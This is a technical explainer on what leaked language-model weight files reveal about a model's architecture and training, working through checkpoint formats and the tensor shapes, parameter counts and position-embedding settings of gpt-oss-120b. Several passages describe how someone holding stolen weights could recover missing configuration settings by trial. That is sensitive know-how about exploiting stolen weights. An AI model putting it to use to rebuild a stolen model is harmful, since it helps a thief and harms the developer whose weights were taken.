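# What leaked language model weights reveal about a model's architecture and training

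## What is in a set of model weights, and what can be learned without running it?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusted. A large model has billions of them. Some developers publish their weights and others restrict access, but weights have also leaked, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Anyone who has the files can learn a good deal about how the developer built the model without running it. They can read some details directly, such as the number of layers, but can only estimate others, such as how fast the developer let the model learn. Much of the training process leaves no trace that anyone knows how to read.

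### From text to token scores

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Raschka observes in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that the leading developers make small changes to the same base design, which makes an unfamiliar set of weights easier to interpret. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the design and lists the learned matrices used at each step.

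A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, most of them common words or fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. That number selects one column of the token embedding matrix, which has a column of learned numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The column is a vector whose length is the model's hidden size. From then until the end of the model, a vector of that length represents each token.

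The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. In attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with the key k_t of every token t in view and computes a share for each:

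α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the shares add up to one. The model multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results, so the tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most. Transformers run many of these attention heads side by side, each with its own matrices. Newer models often save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads use the same key head and value head.

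The simplest feed-forward block is two matrices with a fixed mathematical function between them, though many recent models use three matrices. Large models often replace this block with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel feed-forward networks from which a small router picks a few for each token. According to Raschka, the experts contain more than 90% of the weights in most such models.

Normalisation steps keep the numbers in a workable range. Attention on its own does not account for word order, so the model also needs information about position. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, adds a learned vector for each position. Most newer models use rotary position embedding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and has no learned weights. After the last layer, one more matrix turns each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software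 converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

This description also includes settings that are not weights. In Phuong and Hutter's attention algorithm, the query, key and value matrices are parameters, but the designer fixes the mask, which determines whether a token can draw on later tokens or only on earlier ones. The same matrices can be used with either mask. The mask is easy to guess for a model that predicts the next token, since it cannot look ahead, but other settings of this kind are harder to guess.

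### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is the set of saved files that hold a model's weights at one moment. Most of it is tensors, which are blocks of numbers. Each tensor has a name, a shape (such as 4096 × 2880) and a number format (such as 16 bits per number). Any other contents depend on the file format and on what the developer put in the same folder.

Safetensors is a minimal file format from Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts many openly released models. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is readable text that lists every tensor's name, number format and shape, along with the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file holds the numbers themselves, without gaps. An optional field can hold free-text remarks. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle files, the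 default in the widely used PyTorch software, because opening a pickle file can run arbitrary code, which is a real hazard with a leaked file of unknown origin.

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from GPT-2's header. The tensor "h.10.ln_1.weight" holds 768 numbers of 32 bits each, and its data run from byte 223,154,176 to byte 223,157,248. These 3,072 bytes match the expected four bytes per number. The name indicates that the tensor is part of a normalisation step in layer 10. The remarks field contains only a two-letter code for the format.

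A header can be read without downloading the weights. Hugging Face's sample code fetches a file's first eight bytes over the internet, then the header. The company uses this method to count 176,247,271,424 parameters in BLOOM, an openly released model. An intruder who copied only the first part of each file would therefore get the full list of tensors but few or none of the weights.

GGUF files carry much more. The ggml project, which makes software for running models, designed the format so that a single file could hold everything a program needs to load a model. ggml's *gguf.md* requires every header to name the model's architecture. For a LLaMA-type model, the header must also give the context length, the hidden size, the numbers of layers and attention heads, the width of the feed-forward block and two other settings. Optional fields cover the number of experts, the parent model and the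 training datasets, and the file can also hold the tokenizer's whole vocabulary. The format fixes a problem with the project's earlier ones, which held the tensors and a bare list of settings but gave a program no way to tell which architecture a file belonged to.

The accuracy of these fields depends on the person who filled them in. A wrong layer count will usually stop a model from loading, but a false entry under "datasets" doesn't affect how it runs. Whoever converts a model to GGUF may also rearrange the tensors or store the numbers with fewer bits, so the values may differ from those in the developer's files.

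Most published models come as a folder. The download page for OpenAI's August 2025 model *gpt-oss-120b* lists fifteen safetensors files of four to five gigabytes each, a configuration file of about two kilobytes, a tokenizer file of 28 megabytes, a template for laying out conversations and several smaller files. A subfolder holds the weights in a second layout, with seven weight files, a configuration file of 377 bytes and two lists of tensors, but no tokenizer.

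The 377-byte config file contains sixteen settings. The Hugging Face user witflag posted a duplicate, *AlphaMind / original /config.json*. Its settings include 36 layers, 128 experts with 4 active per token, 64 query heads, and 8 key and value heads. The file contains no learning rate, batch size, or information about data.

A thief might get the weight files without the configuration file. Eight of its sixteen settings determine how many tensors there are or how large they are, so the thief could work those out. The other eight don't affect any tensor's shape. They include the number of experts active per token, the 128-token window that limits attention in some layers, and the constants of the rotary position embedding. For most of these, the software would still run with a wrong guess but would produce worse text or nonsense.

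Sella Nevo, who directed the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, said in an August 2024 interview (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a thief may need a model's exact architecture and cannot always fully infer it from the weights. Nevo considered this a small obstacle compared with the cost of producing such weights oneself. That seems right here, since eight numbers are missing and a thief could narrow down several of them by trial.

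### Inspecting the files and running the model

Static inspection means examining a model's files without giving the model any input. It draws on the names and shapes of the tensors, the accompanying configuration and tokenizer files, and the values of the weights. These sources are not equally reliable. Shapes are very reliable, because the software cannot multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. Names are less so, because a developer could replace them with meaningless strings. A configuration file is usually right about what the model needs to run, but its other information may be outdated or missing. The weight values are hard to fake without changing the model, but interpreting them requires statistics.

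Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide research on trained networks similarly in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. Some methods take the weights as input. Others give the network chosen inputs and analyze its responses, which can be done without access to the weights. Asking a chatbot about its origins is a crude version of the second approach.

Someone who has the weights can also run a text through the model and compute gradients, which measure how a slight change in each weight would affect the model's error on that text. Gradients are useful for testing whether the model was trained on the text, but computing them requires having the text and running the model, so it falls outside static inspection.

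Two models with very different weight values can behave identically. Han and colleagues give the standard example: swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with the matching connections in the next layer, doesn't change the network's output for any input. The position of a single number within a tensor therefore means little by itself. Many methods instead use statistics of a whole tensor, such as its mean, variance and percentiles, which don't depend on the order of the neurons.

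### Architecture, hyperparameters and training recipe

A leak can disclose a model's architecture, its hyperparameters or its training recipe, and discussions of stolen weights often fail to distinguish them. The architecture is the design of the network, including the number of layers, their width and the kind of attention they use. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chose rather than values that the model learned. Broadly, they include the number of layers, but the ones that matter in a leak are mostly settings of the training run, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the batch size (how much text goes into each adjustment) and the optimiser (the rule for making it). The training recipe is everything needed to repeat the run: the data and their order, the hyperparameters, the sequence of training stages and the code.

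*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which grades how completely a developer has released a model, lists sixteen components of a full release. Datasets, preprocessing code, training code, model architecture and model parameters are all separate components, with the architecture classified as code and the parameters as data. Weight files alone supply only the parameters in full. Even a deliberate release may leave out much of the rest. Raschka points out that OpenAI published gpt-oss with its weights and the code to run it, but without training code or datasets, while the developers of the OLMo models released those too.

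The files reveal the most about architecture, because an investigator can read the shapes of the weight tensors directly. A few training settings may appear in a stray metadata field, but an investigator has to infer most of them, with some error, from the values of the weights. The usual way to learn how is to build a model zoo, a collection of networks trained under recorded and deliberately varied conditions, and fit a predictor that estimates the property of interest from weight statistics.

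Han and colleagues report that early studies of this kind predicted both the accuracy and the hyperparameters of networks well. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites work that predicted a network's accuracy from simple statistics for each layer, without running the network on any data. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) reports weaker results. In its experiments, which included the small image-recognition network ResNet-18, simple regressions on the raw weight statistics only partly recovered how well the networks performed and how their error changed as the weights moved. Language models are far larger and have a different structure. Han and colleagues list scaling up to large models as an open question, and they warn that principles worked out in idealised settings often fail to carry over.

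Two sources seem to disagree about how much stolen weights reveal. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick and avowedly informal post, Banerjee says they reveal the architecture "but not much else". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how developers can protect their technical know-how, notes in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but gives no example there. The study counts architectural designs as algorithmic insights, along with training methods and ways of preparing data. The footnote would therefore be true even if a thief learned only the architecture, and Banerjee could agree with it.

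The main uncertainty is how much the values of the weights reveal about training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that a training recipe can exist as code, internal documentation and knowledge in its developers' heads, and that a thief who copies only the weight files gets none of these.

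## How do tensor names and shapes reveal the layers, attention and experts?

Anyone who has the list of tensors in a checkpoint can work out most of the model's architecture with simple arithmetic. The design of gpt-oss-120b partly leaked shortly before its release. The model is a good test of this method because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes its architecture and gives a parameter count for each part.

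The shapes below come from Oakland University's *GPT-OSS*, a set of course slides that explains a simplified copy of the model's code. The code has to declare the shape of every tensor before it can load the weights.

| Tensor | Shape | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding matrix | 201,088 × 2,880 | 1 |
| Output matrix | 201,088 × 2,880 | 1 |
| Query, key and value matrices, joined | 5,120 × 2,880 | 36 |
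| Bias for the above | 5,120 | 36 |
| Attention output matrix | 2,880 × 4,096 | 36 |
| Bias for the above | 2,880 | 36 |
| Attention sinks | 64 | 36 |
| Router matrix | 128 × 2,880 | 36 |
| Router bias | 128 | 36 |
| Experts' first matrices | 128 × 5,760 × 2,880 | 36 |
| Biases for the above | 128 × 5,760 | 36 |
| Experts' last matrices | 128 × 2,880 × 2,880 | 36 |
| Biases for the above | 128 × 2,880 | 36 |
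| Normalisation vectors | 2,880 | 73 |

OpenAI's own files store the expert matrices in compressed form, so they differ slightly from the table, which gives the shapes after unpacking. The loading code of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, reads one tensor with the compressed numbers and another with scaling factors.

### From the list to a design

The number of layers is the easiest thing to find. The name of every tensor inside a layer includes the layer's number, and here the numbers run from 0 to 35, so the model has 36 layers. If OpenAI had replaced the names with random strings, an investigator would lose only the order of the layers and could still count them, because the files would contain 36 matrices of 5,120 × 2,880, 36 routers and so on.

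The embedding matrix measures 201,088 × 2,880. The hidden size is 2,880, since that number recurs in every layer, and the vocabulary size is 201,088, which appears elsewhere only in the output matrix. Having a separate output matrix is a design choice. Some models reuse the embedding matrix to score the next token, and their files usually contain just one matrix of this shape.

One attention tensor holds the query, key and value matrices together and turns a token's 2,880 numbers into 5,120. The split between queries, keys and values can be worked out from the attention output matrix, which takes in 4,096 numbers, the results of all the query heads placed end to end. In ordinary attention a head's result is as long as its query, so the queries also take up 4,096 of the 5,120 numbers. That leaves 1,024 for the keys and values, or 512 each.

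The keys are one eighth as wide as the queries, so the model uses grouped-query attention, in which eight query heads share each key head and value head. If every query head had its own key and value, the joined matrix would produce 12,288 numbers instead of 5,120. Sharing saves memory because the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. For gpt-oss-120b, it stores 1,024 numbers per token in each layer instead of 8,192.

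A second version of the smaller gpt-oss model's files, which follows the layout in Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py*, has separate tensors for the queries, keys and values, named "q_proj", "k_proj" and "v_proj", so an investigator can read off the three widths directly.

The feed-forward tensors have three dimensions, and the size of the extra one is the number of experts. That size is 128, which matches the number of scores the router produces for each token. A model without experts would have two-dimensional matrices here and no router.

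An expert's first matrix turns 2,880 numbers into 5,760, but its last matrix takes only 2,880, so a step in between must halve them. This fits the three-matrix feed-forward block that Raschka describes as standard in recent models. In that block, two matrices process the same input in parallel. The block puts one result, the gate, through a fixed function and multiplies the output by the other result, number by number. The product then goes through the last matrix. The tensor with 5,760 outputs therefore contains two matrices with 2,880 outputs each, and each expert is 2,880 wide. The tensor's name in the Hugging Face layout, "gate_up_proj", supports this reading.

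The experts in this design happen to be as wide as the hidden size. Raschka compares the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with a Qwen3 model of similar size from Alibaba. The Qwen3 model has a hidden size of 2,048, but its experts are only 768 wide. It has 128 experts and 48 layers, while gpt-oss-20b has 32 wider experts and 24 layers. Anyone with both models' tensor lists could make the same comparison.

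The short vectors show how the model normalises its numbers. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Most newer ones use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square and, as Raschka notes, has no shift. gpt-oss-120b has 73 scale vectors, two for each layer and one after the last layer, and no shift vectors. It therefore probably uses RMSNorm, although a developer can also build LayerNorm without the shift.

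Other short vectors are biases, which the model adds after multiplying by a matrix. Raschka had not seen biases in the attention block since GPT-2 and writes that researchers commonly regard them as redundant. They are easy to spot in gpt-oss, and Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *gpt oss*, lists them as on by default for the query, key, value and output matrices. In the course slides, a code comment states that the router has no bias, but the code below it creates one. The list of tensors in the real files would show whether the router has a bias.

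A missing tensor can also be informative. GPT-2 stores its learned position vectors in a separate matrix, and gpt-oss has no such matrix. This is consistent with rotary position embedding, but also with any other way of encoding position without weights.

### Checking the parameter count

Multiplying out the large matrices gives these results, in billions of parameters:

| Part | Calculation | Result | OpenAI's figure |
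|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output | 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 | 1.158 | 1.16 |
| Experts | 3 × 2,880² × 128 × 36 | 114.662 | 114.71 |
| Attention | (2,880 × 5,120 + 4,096 × 2,880) × 36 | 0.956 | 0.96 |
| Total | | 116.776 | 116.83 |

The small gap comes from tensors that the calculation leaves out. The experts' biases add 39.8 million parameters and the routers add 13.3 million, which raises the expert figure to 114.71 billion. OpenAI must have counted both under this heading, since neither alone accounts for the gap. The remaining biases, the sinks and the normalisation vectors bring the total to 116,829,156,672, or 116.83 billion.

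The same method works for gpt-oss-20b. With 24 layers, 32 experts and all other sizes unchanged, it gives 20.91 billion parameters, as in the model card. Raschka finds it unusual that the two models differ only in those two numbers, since Alibaba varied many more dimensions between its Qwen3 models. He speculates that OpenAI may have trained the large model first, removed some layers and experts, and then trained the remainder further. We can't test this from the shapes, because a model trained from scratch could have the same ones.

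A matching total confirms that the list of tensors is complete, but not that the investigator has understood what they do, since their sizes add up to the same number either way. The model card's description of the design is a better test of that understanding. The card lists 36 layers, a hidden size of 2,880 and 128 experts, all of which match. It also lists 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, which can't be worked out from the large matrices alone.

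### The number of attention heads

The shapes of the query and key matrices don't determine the number of attention heads. A query width of 4,096 and a key width of 512 could mean 64 query heads and 8 key heads of 64 numbers each, or 32 query heads and 4 key heads of 128. Either way, the matrices are the same size and eight query heads share each key head. If the true head size were 64 and the software assumed 128, the weights would load without an error, but the software would split the queries and keys in the wrong places and divide their products by √128 instead of √64, and the model would write worse text.

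gpt-oss has one more tensor that helps. In ordinary attention a head's shares always add up to one, so a head has to draw on some token even when none is relevant. OpenAI changed the formula by adding a learned number s to the denominator:

α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / (exp(s) + Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d))

When s is large compared with the other terms, all the shares are close to zero and the head contributes almost nothing. This is OpenAI's version of an "attention sink", an idea for which it cites earlier research by MIT HAN Lab. The lab explains that the change adds one learned number per head, so the length of the sink vector is the number of query heads. In the course code it is 64, so each head is 4,096 / 64 = 64 numbers long and there are 512 / 64 = 8 key-value heads, as the model card states.

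This relies on knowing what the vector is for. In a file with scrambled names, an investigator might mistake a vector of 64 numbers for a scale applied within each head, and so take its length as the size of a head instead of the number of heads. For gpt-oss the mistake would do no harm, because 64 × 64 = 4,096 and both readings give 64 heads of size 64. In a model where the two numbers differ, the mistake would swap them.

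Many models have no sink vector, including an older model with eight experts whose tensors are listed by Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers. Its query matrix is 6,144 × 6,144 and its key matrix is 6,144 × 1,024, so six query heads share each key head. These widths fit either 48 query heads of 128 numbers or 96 of 64. The correct number, 48, appears in the settings stored at the top of the file. A thief without those settings would probably guess 48, since 128 is a common head size, but would have to run the model to be sure.

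### The number of experts used for each token

Tensor shapes don't reveal some settings, including the number of experts that the router picks. For gpt-oss-120b, an investigator can work out this number from the count of active parameters, which are the parameters used to process one token. OpenAI's model card lists 5.13 billion of them.

OpenAI counts the output matrix as active but leaves out the embedding matrix, from which the model looks up only one vector per token. The output matrix, attention tensors, routers and normalisation vectors total 1.548 billion parameters. Each expert has 3 × 2,880² weights and 8,640 biases, so using one expert in each of 36 layers adds 0.896 billion.

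| Experts used per token | Active parameters |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.34 billion |
| 4 | 5.13 billion |
| 8 | 8.72 billion |

Only four experts give the published figure of 5.13 billion active parameters. Three would give 4.24 billion and five 6.03 billion, so rounding can't explain the match. The result also doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice about the embedding matrix, because no whole number of experts would give 5.13 billion if both large vocabulary matrices counted as active, or if neither did.

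The thief of an unpublished model wouldn't have such a figure. The most direct alternative would be to run the model on ordinary text with different numbers of experts per token and keep the setting that predicts the text best. There are at most 128 settings to try, and in practice far fewer, because developers use many experts so that each token needs only a small fraction of them.

### Design choices that leave the shapes unchanged

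The fixed function inside the feed-forward block has no weights of its own. Raschka notes that most recent models use one called Swish, while Google's Gemma models still use GELU, an older one. A switch from one to the other would leave every tensor the same size. gpt-oss has a less common variant. If g is a number from the gate and u the matching number from the other matrix, the course code computes

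g · σ(1.702 g) · (u + 1)

where σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Before this step the code also limits g and u to at most 7. OpenAI calls its version "unconventional" in a footnote to the model card and mentions the clipping and a "residual connection". The latter appears to be the added 1, which lets the gate's value through even when u is zero.

The configuration file would give a thief only part of this formula. SemiAnalysis' *gptoss 120b*, a summary of the model's published specifications, lists the limit of 7 among the settings in that file. The number 1.702 isn't among the sixteen settings in OpenAI's shorter configuration file. It is a constant in a version of the model's code on the hosting site GitCode, and the added 1 is also in the code in the course slides.

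Programmers who have the published code can still write different versions of the function. The slides limit g to the range from −7 to 7, while EasyDeL, a software library with its own implementation of gpt-oss, limits g only from above. Both versions fit the same tensors. The difference hardly matters, because the sigmoid is so close to zero for any g below −7 that the result changes by less than 0.0004. Leaving out the added 1 would be far more damaging. Someone reconstructing the function by trial and error could therefore get the model working well without finding the exact formula.

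A tensor's shape also doesn't determine the order in which a developer packs several matrices into it. The experts' first tensor has 5,760 rows, half for the gate and half for the other matrix, and the rows of the two matrices alternate. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gpt_oss.gpt_oss_bridge*, a tool that converts the weights for the company's training software, has separate routines to interleave the rows and to separate them. A program that split the tensor into a top and bottom half would run, but it would multiply the wrong numbers together.

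The order of the axes can also differ between versions. The course code stores the experts' first matrices as 128 × 5,760 × 2,880, while the GitCode version stores them as 128 × 2,880 × 5,760. The shape reveals the order for these matrices, but the experts' last matrices are square (2,880 × 2,880), so a program could apply them transposed without triggering an error.

The tensor shapes don't reveal the 128-token attention window either. The window applies to every second layer (layers 0, 2, 4 and so on in the course code), but all 36 layers have the same tensor shapes because the window is only a rule about which scores to ignore. This rule varies widely between models. According to Raschka, Gemma 2 also applies a window to every second layer, but with 4,096 tokens, while Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for each full-attention layer and a window of 1,024 tokens.

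The shapes also don't show whether the model normalises its vectors before or after each attention and expert block. OpenAI does it before, but the scale vectors would have the same length either way. The shapes don't show how the model weights the experts' outputs either. OpenAI converts the four highest router scores into weights that add up to one. A program that instead converted all 128 scores and kept the four largest weights unchanged would give the experts too little influence.

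Finding these settings by trial and error is harder when several are wrong at once, because the model may keep producing nonsense until all of them are right. Published code for a related model would help a thief more than any further study of the shapes.

### Latent attention, shared experts and other designs

Tensor lists also show clearly how some recent models differ from gpt-oss. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses latent attention, which saves memory by compressing keys and values instead of sharing them between heads. Where gpt-oss has key and value matrices, Ollama's tensor list for this model shows a matrix of 2,048 × 576, a normalisation vector of 512 numbers and a second matrix of 512 × 4,096.

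The first matrix compresses a token's 2,048 numbers to 576. The normalisation vector has length 512, which shows that the 576 consist of two parts, 512 and 64. The second matrix expands the 512 numbers into keys and values for all the heads. The other 64 skip this matrix and form an extra piece of key, shared by all heads, that carries the rotary position information. While generating text, the software needs to keep only the 576 numbers for each token in each layer, instead of the 4,096 that the second matrix produces. The number of heads is again ambiguous, since 4,096 fits 16 heads with 128 numbers each for key and value, or 32 heads with 64 each.

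Newer models have kept this arrangement. A Hugging Face listing for a 2026 model, converted to another format, includes a 2,048 × 576 matrix named "kv_a_proj_with_mqa" and a normalisation vector of length 512. The model's first layer also has plain feed-forward matrices of 2,048 × 10,240 and 10,240 × 2,048, with no dimension for experts. A tensor list can therefore show that only some of a model's layers use experts. For such a model, multiplying one layer's parameters by the number of layers would give a badly wrong total.

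Shared experts are just as easy to recognise because they have their own tensors. In many mixture-of-experts models, one shared expert processes every token while the router picks the others. Ollama lists a 2026 model from Alibaba's Qwen family with a 512 × 2,048 × 256 tensor for the last matrices of its 256 ordinary experts, and a separate 512 × 2,048 matrix for the shared one. gpt-oss has no such extra matrix, and Raschka confirms that it has no shared expert. The number of ordinary experts used per token, eight in the Qwen model and four in gpt-oss, appears only in each file's settings.

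The Qwen model also mixes two kinds of attention. Some of its layers use linear attention, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. These layers have extra tensors with names beginning "ssm_". Because the two kinds of attention need different weights, the tensor names show which layers use each kind, but they don't show the windows in gpt-oss.

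Another model of this kind in Ollama's registry has numbered blocks that each contain only half of a usual layer, so counting every block as a full layer would overstate its depth compared with a model like gpt-oss. Block 0 contains only "ssm_" tensors and a normalisation vector, while block 1 contains 128 experts and a shared expert but no attention matrices. The normalisation vector in block 1 is named "attn_norm", although the block has no attention. The experts in this block have a first matrix and a last matrix but no gate, which suggests the older two-matrix feed-forward design.

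Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Hugging Face record of a model from this Chinese developer, shows how much names can reveal without shapes. It includes a long list of the parts that Z.ai did not compress to eight bits. Normalisation vectors named "q_a_layernorm" and "kv_a_layernorm" indicate latent attention, with compressed queries as well as compressed keys and values. Routers appear from layer 3 onwards, so layers 0 to 2 are presumably ordinary feed-forward layers. Each router has a "score correction bias", a vector that developers commonly use to spread tokens more evenly over the experts.

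The list also includes an "indexer" in layers 0, 1 and 2 and then in every fourth layer from 6 to 78. An indexer is a small network that selects which earlier tokens the main attention uses. The spacing suggests that the layers in between reuse the latest selection, although the names alone can't establish that. Layer 78 has several parts that no other layer has, including "eh_proj" and "shared_head", which match a common add-on that helps a model predict more than one token ahead. If layer 78 is that add-on, the main model has 78 layers, numbered 0 to 77, and counting every numbered layer would give one too many.

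## What do the files show about context length and number precision?

A model's context length is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including its own reply. In some older models, the tensor list shows it directly. GPT-2's matrix of learned position vectors has one row per position, 1,024 in all, so the model has no vector for a 1,025th token. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several models from 2019 to 2022 that learned positions this way. Newer models with rotary position embedding have no tensor dimension that corresponds to the context length, so an investigator has to find it in the configuration file.

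### How the rotation works

Rotary position embedding splits each head's query and key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair (x, y) as a point on a plane. For the token at position m, the software rotates pair i by the angle mθ_i:

x′ = x cos(mθ_i) − y sin(mθ_i)

y′ = x sin(mθ_i) + y cos(mθ_i)

θ_i = b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the length of the query, i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is a constant called the base. Rotating a query at position m and a key at position n changes the angle between them by (m − n)θ_i, so the positions affect the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens.

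Pair i completes a full turn every 2π·b^(2i/d) tokens, which is its wavelength. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token, so its wavelength is 6.3 tokens whatever the base. The other pairs turn more slowly, and a larger base slows them further. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens but their angles soon repeat, while slow pairs can distinguish tokens that are far apart.

Developers tend to choose larger bases for longer texts. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, list a base of 10,000 for the first LLaMA model, with a context of 2,048 tokens, and 500,000 for Llama 3, with 8,192. They also calculate the smallest base at which a model can still favour a relevant token over a random one at every distance in its context. This minimum is about 27,000 for a context of 4,000 tokens and 7.8 million for 128,000. When they trained a two-billion-parameter model on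 4,096-token texts with a base of only 100, it could retrieve information from only about the last 500 tokens. They acknowledge that the minimum isn't strict, and Llama 2, with a context of 4,096 tokens, has a base below it, at 10,000.

### The settings of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's configuration file lists a rotary embedding base of 150,000, an original context length of 4,096 tokens and a scaling factor of 32. The scaling factor is for YaRN, a method of extending the context length of models that use rotary embedding. Multiplying 4,096 by 32 gives 131,072 tokens, the context length in the model card.

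*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that slow pairs never complete a circle during training on short texts, so a longer text would rotate them to angles that did not occur in training. YaRN slows these pairs by the extension factor, so that the longer text covers the same range of angles as before. It leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, because the model needs them to distinguish the order of nearby tokens, and slows the pairs in between by an intermediate amount. It also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, which makes attention more selective over long texts. For an extension factor of 32, this constant is (0.1 ln 32 + 1)², or about 1.81.

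gpt-oss-120b has 32 pairs per head. Under the formula in Oakland University's course code, pairs 0 to 8 keep their speed, pairs 9 to 17 slow down partly, and pairs 18 to 31 turn 32 times more slowly. The table shows how many tokens some of them need for a full circle.

| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 150,000 | Base 150,000 with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 63 | 124 | 124 |
| 16 | 628 | 2,430 | 13,800 |
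| 24 | 6,280 | 47,900 | 1.5 million |
| 31 | 47,100 | 649,000 | 20.8 million |

These values suggest that OpenAI first trained the model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens and extended the context later. A comment in the course code gives 4,096 as the training context length. The base of 150,000 also fits, since it is well above the minimum that Men and colleagues calculate for 4,000 tokens and far below their minimum for 128,000. The comparison is rough because the minimum also depends on the head size. Training on short texts first saves computation because the number of query-key comparisons in full attention grows with the square of the text's length.

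The settings don't show how long the training texts were in the extension stage. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 by the same factor from the same original length in 600 training steps, 400 at a factor of 16 and 200 at a factor of 32. They trained it only on segments of about 64,000 tokens, but it still worked at 128,000. OpenAI may likewise have trained gpt-oss on texts shorter than 131,072 tokens, but its model card doesn't give their length.

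The extension doesn't change the tensor list either, because YaRN has no learnable parameters, as *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) points out. Checkpoints from before and after it would have the same tensor names and shapes and differ only in their values.

### Sliding windows

Every second layer of gpt-oss-120b uses a 128-token sliding window, so each token in those layers attends only to itself and the 127 tokens before it. At full context length, a windowed layer stores about 131,000 numbers in memory for keys and values, while an ordinary layer stores 134 million.

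The tensor list doesn't show which layers have a window, because the window applies only after the learned matrices have produced the queries, keys and values. OpenAI's 377-byte configuration file gives the window's length but doesn't identify the layers either, so a thief with only that file would need the code or a good guess. OpenAI's longer configuration file lists the type of each of the 36 layers, and SemiAnalysis notes that layers with a window alternate strictly with layers without one.

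The model card could mislead someone trying to rebuild the software from it. OpenAI writes that it used YaRN to extend the context of the "dense" layers, meaning those without a window. The windowed layers don't need a longer range, but the course code applies the same YaRN rotation to every layer. A program that kept the original rotation in the windowed layers would therefore compute slightly different attention scores.

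### Working without the configuration file

Someone with only the weights could look for the base, the YaRN factor and the window by trial, as with the number of experts per token. This requires running the model, so it goes beyond static inspection. The window has no effect on passages of up to 128 tokens, so a tester could use these to look for the base and the YaRN factor first, then use longer passages to find the window. However, the slowest pairs barely rotate over 128 tokens, so the tester would have to return to them with long texts.

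Published conventions would shorten the search. Two further YaRN constants mark where the slowing begins and ends, and gpt-oss uses the values that Peng and colleagues recommend for the LLaMA family, 1 and 32. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives lower and upper limits for the base. The upper limit exists because a very large base makes the slowest rotations too small for the computer's arithmetic to register.

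The tester also has to know which numbers form a pair. The gpt-oss code pairs the first number of a 64-number query with the 33rd, the second with the 34th, and so on. Jonasson (2025) notes in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* that DeepSeek-V2-Lite pairs neighbouring numbers.

A model can predict text well on average and still fail at long range. When Men and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 32,000-token texts with different bases, the models predicted text about equally well, but those with too small a base were much worse at finding a particular sentence. Those models had adapted to their bases, whereas a stolen model run with the wrong base has not, but a tester would still be wise to include a retrieval task.

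### Traces of the rotation in the weights

The weight values contain some information about position. Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, measured the typical size of the numbers in each row of the query and key matrices. Each row produces one number of a query or key, so it belongs to one rotating pair. Ding trained small models, with 70 million parameters, that were identical except for which rows got which rotation speed. In one comparison of two such models, the pattern of growth in row sizes correlated at 0.98 when Ding matched the rows by speed, but at only 0.01 for queries and 0.06 for keys when Ding matched them by their place in the matrix.

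This could help determine whether a model without a position matrix uses rotary embedding or no position embedding at all, which the tensor list leaves open. NVIDIA (2025) used no position embedding in the attention layers of its Nemotron 3 models because the models' Mamba layers already carry information about word order. Ding also trained one model without any position embedding. The sizes of its query and key rows matched much less well pair by pair than in the rotary models (0.39 against 0.90) and much better row by row (0.85 against 0.26). An investigator could look for this difference without running the model, but Ding's comparison is based on a single small model.

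Estimating the training length is harder. Jonasson found that unusually large numbers in queries and keys cluster in pairs that rotate less than a full circle within the context length. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model with a context of 2,048 tokens, the numbers are much larger in pair 11, which makes less than one turn, than in pair 10, which makes slightly more than one. Jonasson measured this on a running model, but the sizes of the rows in the query matrix might show a similar jump. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) already uses those sizes to estimate how much a model relies on each number in the query.

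Such a jump would still leave both the base and the training length unknown. If it came between pairs 17 and 18 of a model with gpt-oss's head size, the training length would be between about 3,500 and 5,100 tokens with a base of 150,000, but between about 840 and 1,120 with a base of 10,000.

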